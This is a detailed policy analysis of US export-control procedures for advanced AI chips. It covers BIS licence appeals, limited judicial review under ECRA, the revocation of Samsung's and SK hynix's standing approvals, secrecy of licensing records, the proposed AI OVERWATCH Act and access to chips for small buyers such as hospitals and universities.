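Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 756*, the appeal goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. The seller must explain in writing how the decision harms it and why BIS should change the decision. It can request an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary can refuse. The Under Secretary must issue a final decision, with written reasons, within a "reasonable time", which the regulation does not define.

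This review is not independent. Jeffrey Kessler, the current Under Secretary, was closely involved in the H200 approvals, so a seller appealing an H200 refusal would be asking him to check how BIS had applied a policy he helped shape. He could hand the appeal to someone else, but only to another BIS official.

An appeal does not suspend the original decision unless the Under Secretary agrees. A seller refused a licence had no permission to begin with, so this matters mainly after a revocation, which can come without notice. If the chips are already at sea, the Bureau of Industry and Security can order the carrier to return them or unload them at a port on the way.

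The appeals procedure does not cover civil penalties, which have their own procedure, or BIS's replies to companies that ask to leave the Entity List. The widest exclusion is for regulations. For example, a Malaysian data centre operator cannot appeal against BIS's decision to treat Malaysia as a diversion risk, because BIS made that decision in a rule. The operator can ask BIS to change the rule at any time, but BIS has no deadline for answering.

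If BIS doesn't decide on an application, the applicant has no refusal to appeal. The 1979 export control statute let applicants sue to make the Commerce Department meet its deadlines, but ECRA has no such provision.

### What the buyer can do

Under Part 756, "any person directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action may appeal. A Chinese cloud provider that loses 10,000 chips because of such an action could argue that it qualifies. But BIS sends the notice to the applicant, which is the seller, and the 45 days to appeal a refusal run even if the buyer doesn't know about it. The buyer depends on the seller for BIS's reasons and a copy of the application.

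The seller may not want to contest the decision. If chips are scarce, it can sell the same ones to another buyer, and it will soon need BIS's approval for other sales. For the buyer, those 10,000 chips might be all the chips for a planned data centre.

A buyer is better placed to appeal when it can apply in its own name, as it can for validated end user (VEU) status. Part 756 does not specifically exclude appeals against refusal of that status. But a committee of several departments decides, so BIS could argue that the refusal was not its own action. An appeal over the UAE list would be more awkward still, because the Secretary of Commerce decides who joins it and a refused company would be asking the Under Secretary to overrule the Secretary.

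The buyer's government has few legal options. *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026), a law journal comment whose author shares a surname with Nvidia's general counsel, reviews them. The International Court of Justice cannot hear a complaint about export controls unless the United States consents. The World Trade Organization could hear one, but the losing side can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body that has no judges. Sovereign immunity prevents a foreign state from suing the United States in American courts. Governments therefore negotiate, as Singapore has since the November 2026 rule.

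### What ECRA leaves to the courts

Most US agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence. A court can also order an agency to act if the agency has delayed unreasonably. Before withdrawing a licence, an agency usually has to tell the holder what it did wrong and give it a chance to correct it.

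None of this applies to a refused or revoked chip licence. The U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts almost everything done under ECRA from those parts of the APA. The two exceptions concern penalties for violations and sanctions under the rules against foreign boycotts. The 1979 statute had a nearly identical exemption, and the National Academies described it as the only major export control statute to have one.

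Congress restricted court review of BIS decisions, but a company can still sue on the ground that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. To win, it must show that it has no other way to get review and that BIS plainly broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

#### The Changji case

The main precedent on ECRA involves Changji Esquel Textile, which runs a cotton spinning mill in Xinjiang. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour, which the company denies. Changji pointed out that the clause in ECRA creating the list refers to threats such as weapons, terrorism and attacks on infrastructure, while human rights appear in a different part of the statute.

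The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument in 2022. Writing for three judges in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Katsas (2022) relied on another clause that lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law. Protecting human rights is among the law's purposes, and nothing in ECRA forbids using the list for it, so Commerce had not broken a clear prohibition. The court quoted an earlier decision comparing such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy.

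Changji also argued that Commerce had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" before it lists a company. Katsas doubted that a company can base an *ultra vires* claim on a breach of a regulation. Even if it can, the court saw "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation".

This part of the ruling weakens every published criterion in the chip rules. If BIS refused an H200 licence because it had miscounted Nvidia's American sales and wrongly concluded that the order exceeded the 50% cap, a court applying the APA could correct the mistake. Under the Changji ruling, the seller would almost certainly lose, because the error would be factual and the cap appears only in a regulation. The seller would have a much better case if BIS charged a fee for considering the application, because ECRA itself forbids such fees.

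In a case about a nuclear waste licence, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) has since confirmed how narrow these claims are. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* argues that they will remain valuable, and notes that they have succeeded against some of President Trump's most aggressive uses of power. These claims are less useful against BIS because ECRA contains few clear prohibitions.

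#### Constitutional claims

A company can also bring a constitutional claim. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 the same appeals court ruled partly in Ralls's favor, holding that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond.

A refused chip buyer would struggle to use the Ralls ruling, because Ralls already owned its projects and the buyer does not yet own the chips. American courts have also long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. A foreign company with no presence or property in the United States generally can't claim due process.

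Teter considers two other constitutional arguments. A company could argue that Congress gave BIS too much power with too little guidance, but courts rarely strike down a statute on that ground. An American company that suffered severe losses might seek compensation for a "taking" of its property. If it won, it would receive money but not a licence, and Teter thinks such a claim is almost certainly premature.

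#### The Pentagon's list

Chinese companies have had more success challenging the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, which is subject to the APA. On 7 August 2026 a federal judge in Washington temporarily barred the department from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a drug research company. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the judge concluded that all three of the department's reasons were factually deficient.

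Alibaba has sued over its own place on the list, citing the APA and the First and Fifth Amendments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. It can therefore ask a judge to examine the Pentagon's evidence that it helps the Chinese military, but a judge would probably not examine the same evidence if BIS relied on it to refuse Alibaba H200s.

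### Samsung and SK hynix lose their standing approval

The best-documented withdrawal of a standing approval concerns memory-chip factories in China. Samsung and SK hynix used VEU status to import American chip-making tools for them. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced a rule removing that status from Samsung's plant, SK hynix's plant, and a third plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought from Intel.

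The formal notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), states that the End-User Review Committee "determined to remove" the three companies but gives no reason. BIS gave one in its press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), which called the programme a Biden-era loophole that put US companies at a disadvantage because no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege.

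BIS did not accuse Samsung or SK hynix of breaking any condition, so better security or more careful records would not have saved their status. BIS had always reserved the right to revoke a VEU authorisation, without listing the grounds for doing so.

The companies had 120 days from 2 September to get ordinary licences. BIS said it intended to approve what they needed to keep running, but not tools for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. It expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, requiring 495 hours of paperwork, or just under half an hour each. That estimate excludes the time a factory might spend waiting for an answer.

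Neither Samsung nor SK hynix had an obvious way to appeal its removal. BIS removed them by amending a regulation, and Part 756 excludes appeals against regulations. *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, which contains the committee's procedures, does not mention a hearing for the company. Neither company is known to have sued, and a lawsuit would have had little chance because the APA was unavailable.

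#### Annual licences

On 30 December 2025, the day before the old approvals ended, Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that the United States had granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026 (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose Nanjing factory lost its VEU status at the same time, also got an annual licence. TSMC said in a statement that this allowed deliveries "without the need for individual vendor licenses" (Cao, 2025, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*).

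The new licence allows TSMC to do much the same as VEU status did, but it expires after a year unless BIS renews it. VEU status lasted until BIS ended it. Officials who want something from a company can now put pressure on it without taking any action, because its licence will lapse.

An annual licence may give a company more formal rights than VEU status did. If BIS refuses to renew the licence, it has to send a notice of intent to deny with at least some reasons, and the applicant can appeal. But neither right helps much if the factory's permission expires before BIS decides.

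The companies have fared better than the August 2025 announcement suggested. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both are increasing their spending on equipment for their Chinese plants through 2027. Samsung told Reuters that it was modernising in close contact with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). BIS may have relaxed its stated opposition to upgrades, or the companies may be using tools that don't need an American licence.

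SK hynix is now also bargaining for a licence that would let its American subsidiary, Solidigm, install more equipment in unused space at Dalian. *World's most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026) relays a Reuters report that SK hynix has made the licence a condition of investing in American factories. The planned investment is about $45 billion for two plants in Marcy, New York, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), so this remedy is not available to companies without that much to spend.

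### Getting off the Entity List

The same committee decides whom to add to the Entity List and whom to remove, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Removing a company takes more votes than adding one, just as granting VEU status takes more votes than revoking it.

| | VEU list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to restrict a company | Majority, to remove it | Majority, to add it |
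| Vote to favour a company | Unanimous, to approve it | Unanimous, to remove it |
| Published reason for the restriction | None in the 2025 rule | Usually a short one |
| What the company can file | A new application | A request for removal |
| Appeal if the committee refuses | Unclear | None |

A company on the Entity List has some idea what it needs to answer. In September 2025, for example, BIS added an Indian company, AR Sales, to the list for diverting American goods to Russia or trying to (Federal Register, 2025). AR Sales could send BIS shipping records to show that the goods had gone elsewhere, but Samsung had no similar allegation to disprove.

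One department can keep a company on the Entity List even if all the others want to remove it. A department that loses the vote can appeal, but the company cannot. The reply to the company contains only the decision and a statement that it is final, so a rejected company does not learn which part of its evidence failed. In a law review comment, Moloney (2025) criticises Entity List decisions for poor transparency and long delays.

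The Chinese chipmaker Yangtze Memory Technologies has tried to get fuller reasons for its listing through freedom of information law. BIS listed the company in December 2022, and its law firm, Husch Blackwell, requested the committee's documents the following September. BIS found 553 pages and withheld them all at first, but later released 141 in full or in part. In October 2025 a judge ruled that BIS had not adequately justified withholding the rest, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). The judge did not order BIS to release them, so almost three years after the listing the company still did not have the full case against it.

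### The EU and the UK

European exporters have stronger rights. The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation lets national authorities refuse, suspend or revoke an export authorisation, and requires them to inform the other member states and the Commission when they do. It leaves appeals to national law. The duty to give the exporter reasons comes from national law and general principles of EU law.

In Germany, the export licensing office normally has to explain a refusal. The exporter can object within a month, and can challenge the refusal in an administrative court if the office upholds it. The court can examine the facts, but it gives considerable deference to the government's foreign policy judgments.

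The United Kingdom's Export Control Order 2008 requires the government to give a refused applicant its reasons in writing. The applicant then has 28 days to appeal to the Secretary of State. The deadline is shorter than the American one, and the appeal is no more independent, because it goes to the government that refused the licence. More importantly, the British process, unlike the American one, lets the applicant then ask the High Court to review the decision.

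British courts also hear challenges to export licensing decisions from people other than the applicant. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, challenged licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia. A foreign buyer whose order was cancelled seems to have at least as good a claim to be heard in court, although only the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of State.

### Reviewing secret evidence

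Governments have practical reasons to limit review. BIS may refuse a sale because an informant reports that the data centre works for the Chinese army, and disclosing the report could expose the informant. A judge who lets chips leave while a case continues cannot bring them back if the government wins. Judges are also poorly placed to assess how a sale would affect relations with China.

The worry about speed applies much more to revocations than to refusals. The chips stay where they are while a seller challenges a refusal in court, but shipments may continue for months if a judge blocks a revocation. Even so, BIS gave Samsung and SK hynix 120 days before their removal took effect, and could have held a hearing in that time.

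Under Part 756, BIS may already submit classified evidence to a judge privately, without showing it to the company or its lawyers. The provision does not give anyone a right to review, but it would help protect secrets where a court can hear the case. Judges also do not automatically side with companies when they examine national security evidence. In 2025, one upheld the Pentagon's relisting of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors.

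A private submission protects the informant but prevents the company from correcting mistakes in it. If the informant confused two data centres with similar names, the judge might have no way of knowing. In 2012 a federal appeals court in California dealt with this problem after the Treasury froze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon. It ruled that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it.

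British courts can appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the party not allowed to see it. Once the advocate has seen the evidence, they generally cannot discuss it with that party, which makes it hard to find an innocent explanation. EU law requires a minimum of disclosure in some cases. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Britain had to tell a man it had excluded on security grounds at least the essence of the case against him. A company refused an export licence would have to persuade a court that the same minimum applies to licence applicants.

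The Saudi arms case tested the British method on export licences. Special advocates took part in closed hearings, and in 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by failing to assess whether past Saudi air strikes had broken international humanitarian law. The court left the foreign policy to ministers but told them to retake the decisions, which they did before resuming licensing in 2020. So a court can review export decisions that rest on secret evidence without making them itself, although the pressure group that brought the case won a better procedure and did not end the exports.

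The same limit would apply to chips. Review works best when a refusal depends on a fact, such as who owns a company or whether a server went missing. It would help a buyer much less if BIS refused it because of a ceiling on quantities, or because the buyer's government had offered too little in a negotiation. Samsung and SK hynix lost their status through a change of policy, so even a court applying the APA might only have required BIS to explain why it had reversed its 2023 decision.

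## What Congress and the public are told

When BIS refuses a company a licence, it gives the company at least a partial explanation. Everyone else usually gets none, because licence records are confidential unless someone with authority releases them. Congress can see much more than the public if it asks, but BIS can grant a licence without waiting for Congress's opinion.

### The secrecy clause

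The rule is in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section for export controls, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), which is part of ECRA. It covers almost everything that passes between BIS and a company:

- licence applications and the licences themselves
- requests for BIS's opinion on a product or a planned deal, and BIS's answers
- decisions on licences, and information about those decisions
- evidence from investigations
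- information that either side provides under an international agreement.

It also covers the reports that companies must submit to BIS. The item on advisory opinions matters for the UAE list because a company applies to join the list by requesting such an opinion. The public can see which companies BIS adds, but not which ones applied unsuccessfully.

The Secretary of Commerce can release confidential information about licence applications after deciding that release is "in the national interest". The confidentiality clause sets no other test for release and has no expiry date, so an application from 2019 is as protected as a recent one. The clause does not stop a company from announcing its own licence, as TSMC did in December 2025.

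Secrecy encourages companies to be candid. A seller has to tell BIS who its customers are and what they want, and it might say less if its rivals could read the file. Secrecy also keeps suspects from learning about an investigation. The export statute before ECRA had an equivalent clause, and ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)* lists it among those that agencies cited when refusing freedom of information requests in 2008 and 2009.

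Congress exempted BIS only partly from freedom of information law. A requester can still make BIS justify what it withholds, as Yangtze Memory did over its Entity List file, but is unlikely to get a licence application. Exporters' customs filings are also confidential, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, so even someone who knew that BIS had licensed 75,000 chips for Alibaba could not look up how many had left the country.

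### What BIS publishes

| Publication | What an outsider can learn | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the Federal Register | Thresholds, review policies and standard conditions | How officials apply them |
| Lists of validated end users and UAE recipients | Names and, for most validated end users, goods and sites | Refused applicants and each company's own conditions |
| Annual statistics | Totals and processing times for goods of all kinds | Most results for particular chips and buyers |
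| Enforcement cases | What a company did and what it paid | Most investigations that end without a penalty |
| Press statements | Decisions that the government wants to announce | Usually the detailed terms |

The statistics are too broad to help much with chips. BIS has recently handled roughly 40,000 applications a year, so a few dozen for H200s would not be noticeable in the total.

To get more information about export licensing, Congress passed a law that President Trump signed in August 2025. It requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year on licence applications for companies on the Entity List or the military end-user list that are in arms-embargoed countries. The January 2026 policy excludes these companies from H200 sales, so the report would miss the largest chip approvals.

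Companies sometimes disclose information that BIS does not publish. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. The public learned of the requirement from Nvidia's filing to investors. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose important events, but a privately owned buyer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi has no such duty.

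### The release of November 2026

When the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the H200 licensing records on 19 November 2026, its press release credited the chairman, Brian Mast, with using "his authorities" under ECRA. Under that statute, either the chairman or the committee's senior minority member can demand the records from BIS, but only the full committee can publish confidential ones, and only after deciding that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest".

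Inquisitr reports that committee members voted that day to make the documents public, though the press release does not mention a vote. If they did, the disclosure followed the statute, and the press release credited Mast with the committee's decision. A company that suspected Mast of acting alone would have had little recourse, because the clause sets no penalty for a committee that breaks it and the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work.

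The committee has to find that secrecy harms the national interest, which differs slightly from the Secretary's test of whether publication would serve it. Neither has to explain the finding, so a later committee cannot tell from the law how much harm is enough.

J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated article that draws on Reuters, describes the documents. They include a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026 that covers 21 approved applications, BIS's records of its decisions, and details of individual applications. On 19 December 2025, for example, Nvidia asked to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, almost six times the number of Nvidia chips that BIS approved for Tencent. News reports on the release give buyers, quantities and risk ratings, but not BIS's reasons for approving some orders and cutting or refusing others.

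The committee called this the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history, which goes back only to 2018. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the release "unusual". The release also came late, when the records were 192 days old and two days after Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips. If the records had been published in May, Congress and the public could have debated the sales before most of them happened.

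Commerce cited the January rule in response, saying it "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. The rule explains why BIS could consider the applications but not why it chose these buyers. Nvidia told the Washington Examiner that its limited shipments "were legal and authorized by BIS". In their reported replies, neither Commerce nor the two chipmakers disputed the figures or complained that the committee had exposed trade secrets.

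Share prices are only weak evidence of commercial harm. AMD's shares fell 7.7% that day and Nvidia's 3.3%, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.2%. The committee posted its press release less than two hours before trading closed, so some of the fall may have come earlier and for other reasons.

Congress can also question companies directly. On 4 December two House committees published the 253-page record of their interview with Jensen Huang. He answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count reported in EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Much of the secrecy clause does not apply to interviews because the information comes from the company instead of from BIS's files, but interviews depend on what a witness remembers.

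### Rules that take effect before the comments

Most US agencies have to propose a rule, invite comments and answer the important ones before the rule takes effect. ECRA exempts BIS from this procedure, so BIS can issue an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while BIS collects comments. The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, two months before comments are due on 19 January 2027.

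Agencies usually justify this secrecy by arguing that advance notice would defeat the purpose of a control. If BIS had proposed the rule in November and put it into force in March, data centres in Malaysia would have had four months to stock up on chips without a licence. But the press had reported that Commerce was finishing a remote access rule, so well-informed buyers could have started stocking up anyway.

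BIS can also consult companies privately, as it did when Jeffrey Kessler sent Nvidia draft conditions for H200 sales. This avoids warning the whole market, but competitors don't get the same chance to comment.

Congress hears about a rule before the public does. The U.S. Code requires the president to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee before any change to the export regulations, and to explain the reasons. It doesn't let the committees delay the change, and it sets no minimum notice period, so notice the evening before would seem to be enough.

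Comments can still lead BIS to revise a rule. BIS issued its original chip controls in October 2022 as an interim final rule too, and responded to comments when it revised them a year later. Comments on the remote access rule could persuade BIS to define linked data centres more clearly, specify whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined, or set out how a country can get off the diversion-risk list.

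BIS does not have to do any of this, and ECRA limits court review so much that companies have almost no way to sue the agency for ignoring a serious objection. An interim final rule can also stay in force indefinitely, even if BIS never issues a final version.

The Diffusion Rule was also an interim final rule, and Commerce dropped it two days before its comment period ended. The change of administration probably mattered more than any comment companies filed.

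### How Congress reviews arms sales

Congress has a stronger role in major arms sales. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the government to notify Congress before approving a sale above a certain value. The thresholds have long been $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other arms, and are higher for close allies. In April 2025, President Trump directed officials to propose raising them.

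These thresholds would cover most of the China chip approvals. At $30,000 a chip, a sale of about 1,670 H200s reaches $50 million. Even BYD's 4,000 chips, the smallest approval the committee highlighted, would cost about $120 million.

After notifying Congress, the government has to wait 30 days before approving a sale, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale in that time by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each house. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) counts about 300 such resolutions, none of which has stopped a sale. The president can also skip the wait by declaring an emergency.

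Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that the informal stage matters more than the formal notice. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Staff ask for classified briefings and examine the buyer. If a committee's chairman or senior minority member places a hold, the department generally delays the formal notice while they negotiate. A hold has no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a hold.

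The public also learns more about arms than about chips. The Pentagon posts notices of major government-to-government sales online, giving the buyer, the weapons and an estimated price. For sales that companies make under licence, the eCFR's *Disclosure of information* describes a secrecy rule much like ECRA's, except that the countries, types and quantities in approved arms licences are public unless the president decides that releasing them would harm the national interest. If the same rule had applied to chips, BIS would have had to disclose that it had licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s for China, though it could have kept Alibaba's name secret.

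### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Several members of Congress want to copy parts of the arms system. When Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, he promised the same kind of oversight for chip sales to adversaries as for arms sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). The committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

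The bill has changed considerably since then:

| Version | Chips more powerful than the H200 and MI325X | H200s and similar chips | Special power to block a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | Ban for at least two years | 30 days' notice to Congress | Yes, by joint resolution |
| Senate, April 2026 | Ban for at least two years | 30 days' notice, with the application and certifications | No |
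| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | Ban for 18 months | Certification to Congress | None in the sponsor's summary |

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced in April, would have given two committees a copy of each application and proposed licence, including the buyer, quantity and conditions. The committees' workload looks manageable, since BIS approved 21 applications between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, or about one a week.

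BIS would also have had to certify that the government had no information indicating that the buyer supported, even indirectly, a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. BIS could hardly have certified that for Tencent, which was already on the Pentagon's list. The April text would also have cancelled existing licences, including those that Nvidia could otherwise use to resume shipments.

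The version added to the Senate's defence bill in July seems easier for BIS to satisfy. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Commerce would certify that exports would not undermine American supply, violate existing controls on buyers and uses, or help unauthorised parties use the chips remotely. Existing controls exclude military users as BIS defines them, and BIS approved Tencent under them.

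The April text also did not require BIS to publish what it sent to Congress, so the secrecy clause would still have applied. The committees would have seen Nvidia's Tencent application before BIS approved it, but they would have needed the same vote as in November to show it to anyone else.

Opponents say the bill intrudes on the president's power over foreign affairs. When a social media post called it an assault on presidential authority, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied, "Correct." Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and that no court has struck down the similar procedure for arms sales. Khawam is less sure that the procedure would work for chips. The informal stage depends on goodwill between the two branches, but the bill is meant to restrain an administration that disagrees with it.

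Khawam also prefers notice and review to a ban on the most advanced chips, because a ban can outlast the reasons for it. Supporters of a ban reply that review is a weak safeguard because Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way.

By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chip-making equipment. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The next day, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that all three bills were in the House's final version and that Congress expected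 to pass it within days. The main effect the article describes is an 18-month ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern.

### What publication would cost

Companies have an interest in keeping applications private. The Tencent application shows that the company wanted 370,000 more Nvidia chips than BIS had approved. If Huawei's sales staff knew this, Tencent might have to pay more for Chinese chips. Disclosing prices, delivery dates and data centre designs would help competitors even more.

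Publication can also complicate diplomacy. A foreign government might offer fewer security assurances if it expected them to be made public, and a refused sale is harder to revive once both governments have taken public positions. Khawam gives this as a reason the executive branch tolerates confidential review of arms sales, which lets officials quietly withdraw a sale that Congress dislikes.

Yet the most useful facts in the November records had little to do with trade secrets. Outsiders learned about the chipmakers' uniform risk ratings, the apparent ceiling on each buyer and the share of chips for companies on the Pentagon's list, all of which could be published without revealing prices or floor plans.

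Leaks also make some details public while others stay secret. Unnamed sources had already given Reuters some of the buyers' names in May, but the public still lacked the totals. Sources disclose what they want known, and readers have no records to check their claims against.

A government can publish some licensing information without releasing its full files. The United Kingdom releases quarterly figures on the licences it grants and refuses, by destination and type of goods, without naming the companies. The U.S. Code has a more flexible secrecy clause for American investment in foreign technology companies. It allows a public database of certain foreign companies and, where it serves national security, the release of anonymised data. BIS could similarly publish quarterly totals for each chip and country, and release the names after a delay.

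Refusals would be harder to summarize anonymously, because so few companies buy chips on this scale. If BIS reported that it had refused "a Chinese ride-hailing company", most readers would guess DiDi. BIS could instead leave out the type of business and give only the part useful to other applicants, the reason for the refusal, such as a failure to identify a reseller's customers.

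## Access for universities, public services and poorer countries

A university or public hospital may want only a few dozen advanced chips, but it rarely has export control lawyers, round-the-clock site security or a government that can offer to finance data centres in America. The standing approvals have mostly gone to recipients that have these. Apart from government agencies, the UAE list names one Emirati technology group, its cloud company and eight American companies. The approval for agencies excludes state-owned companies and grantees, so a hospital run as a state-owned company or a university laboratory that depends on government grants would apparently still need a licence.

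### Where the computing power is

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute searched the websites of nine large cloud providers in late 2024 for places where customers could rent AI chips. They found hubs in only 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. The count leaves out machines that universities and governments run for themselves, and it gives a hub with a few hundred chips the same weight as one with 50,000. It also records where the chips are, not who may use them, and a researcher in Ghana can rent from a hub in Ireland.

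*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) measured computing power instead. Using public reports on 500 large systems, it estimated that the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of universities and governments shrank. The list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and some Chinese companies probably don't disclose their clusters, so the national shares are rough estimates.

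The evidence on individual researchers is thinner. In 2024 the UN Development Programme published an estimate that 5% of Africa's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. The estimate was based on members of Zindi, an online platform for data science competitions, who are not a random sample of those practitioners.

### How much export rules explain

Export rules explain little of this gap. When the Oxford researchers made their count, BIS required licences to export advanced chips to a little over 40 countries. About 160 countries had no hub, so at least a hundred had neither a hub nor a licence requirement. Exports to Kenya, for example, needed no licence then and need none now, whereas exports to Egypt, which is in country group D:4, do need one.

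Price and power are more obvious obstacles. At an assumed $30,000 each, eight H200s cost $240,000 before the buyer pays for the server, cooling or staff. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 1,000. At full size, it would need about 40% as much power as Kenya's peak demand in 2025, which was about 2,400 megawatts.

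Small buyers also struggle when chips are scarce. According to the newsletter article *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, companies such as CoreWeave and Crusoe borrow heavily to build large clusters, so they build only after a big customer commits for at least three years. By the time a site opens, almost no capacity is left for anyone else. This is one commentator's account of the problem facing American university laboratories, which don't need an export licence to use chips at home.

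Licensing policy can make chips scarcer for third countries. BIS's January 2026 policy on China protects American buyers' supply, but it does not protect a university in Brazil or Kenya if H200 exports to China delay its order.

### The exception for small quantities

The AI Diffusion Rule contained an exception for small buyers, called Low Processing Performance. Sellers could ship up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips to one owner in a calendar year without a licence:

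26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H200s

The White House said in January 2025 that such orders would not count towards a country's quota. It expected the exception to cover most chip orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. BIS let any buyer use the exception, not just these institutions, unless the buyer was located or headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, had its ultimate parent there, or was a prohibited user.

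The Bureau of Industry and Security said the limit was well below what a developer needed to train the most advanced models. Running at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, 1,699 H200s would take about 4.7 years to perform 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for model weights. But the limit reset every January, so a buyer that bought the maximum three years in a row would own 5,097 chips and could perform the same number of operations in about 19 months.

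Buyers and exporters had little paperwork to do. The buyer certified that the order would not take it over the annual limit, and the exporter sent the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to tell BIS about shipments above 3.2 million TPP (more than 202 H200s), and the buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the annual limit.

The exception did not cover sales through distributors, which was a harder condition for many universities. A department that normally bought servers from a local reseller would have needed a supplier willing to export to it directly. BIS had some reason to be strict, because a chain of small resellers is a convenient way to smuggle chips.

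The regulation also covered donated or leased machines. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, an owner headquartered in a top-tier country could count chips against the limit of the organisation that operated them. For example, a Japanese company that owned servers run by a Kenyan university could count them against the university's limit instead of its own.

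The exception was much less useful for building a national cloud. In March 2025 the African company Cassava Technologies announced plans for 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. If the chips were as fast as H200s, Cassava would have needed either a licence or two years' allowances to import them.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that a replacement might drop the exceptions for low volumes of chips, or aim new controls at smuggling in South-east Asia. The November 2026 rule seems to do both. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed several licence exceptions and mentions keeping only the one for chip manufacturing, so the low-volume exceptions are almost certainly gone.

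Losing the exception for small orders makes no difference to most countries, because the worldwide licence requirement has also ended. It does affect small buyers in countries where a licence is still required, such as Egypt, and in the five countries that BIS considers diversion risks, where a requirement has just begun.

### Buying a small cluster in Malaysia

Suppose a public hospital in Penang wants 64 H200s to train a model that reads chest X-rays. Under the Diffusion Rule's exception, a certificate would have been enough, since their total TPP is only about 1 million. Now the supplier needs a licence. BIS has announced no exemption for small orders, universities or hospitals.

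A hospital has to tell its supplier what the chips are for, who will use them and where they will stay. The supplier then applies, and the usual 90-day review begins. Morrison Foerster notes a 30-day grace period for some shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect, so a hospital that had already ordered might avoid this process.

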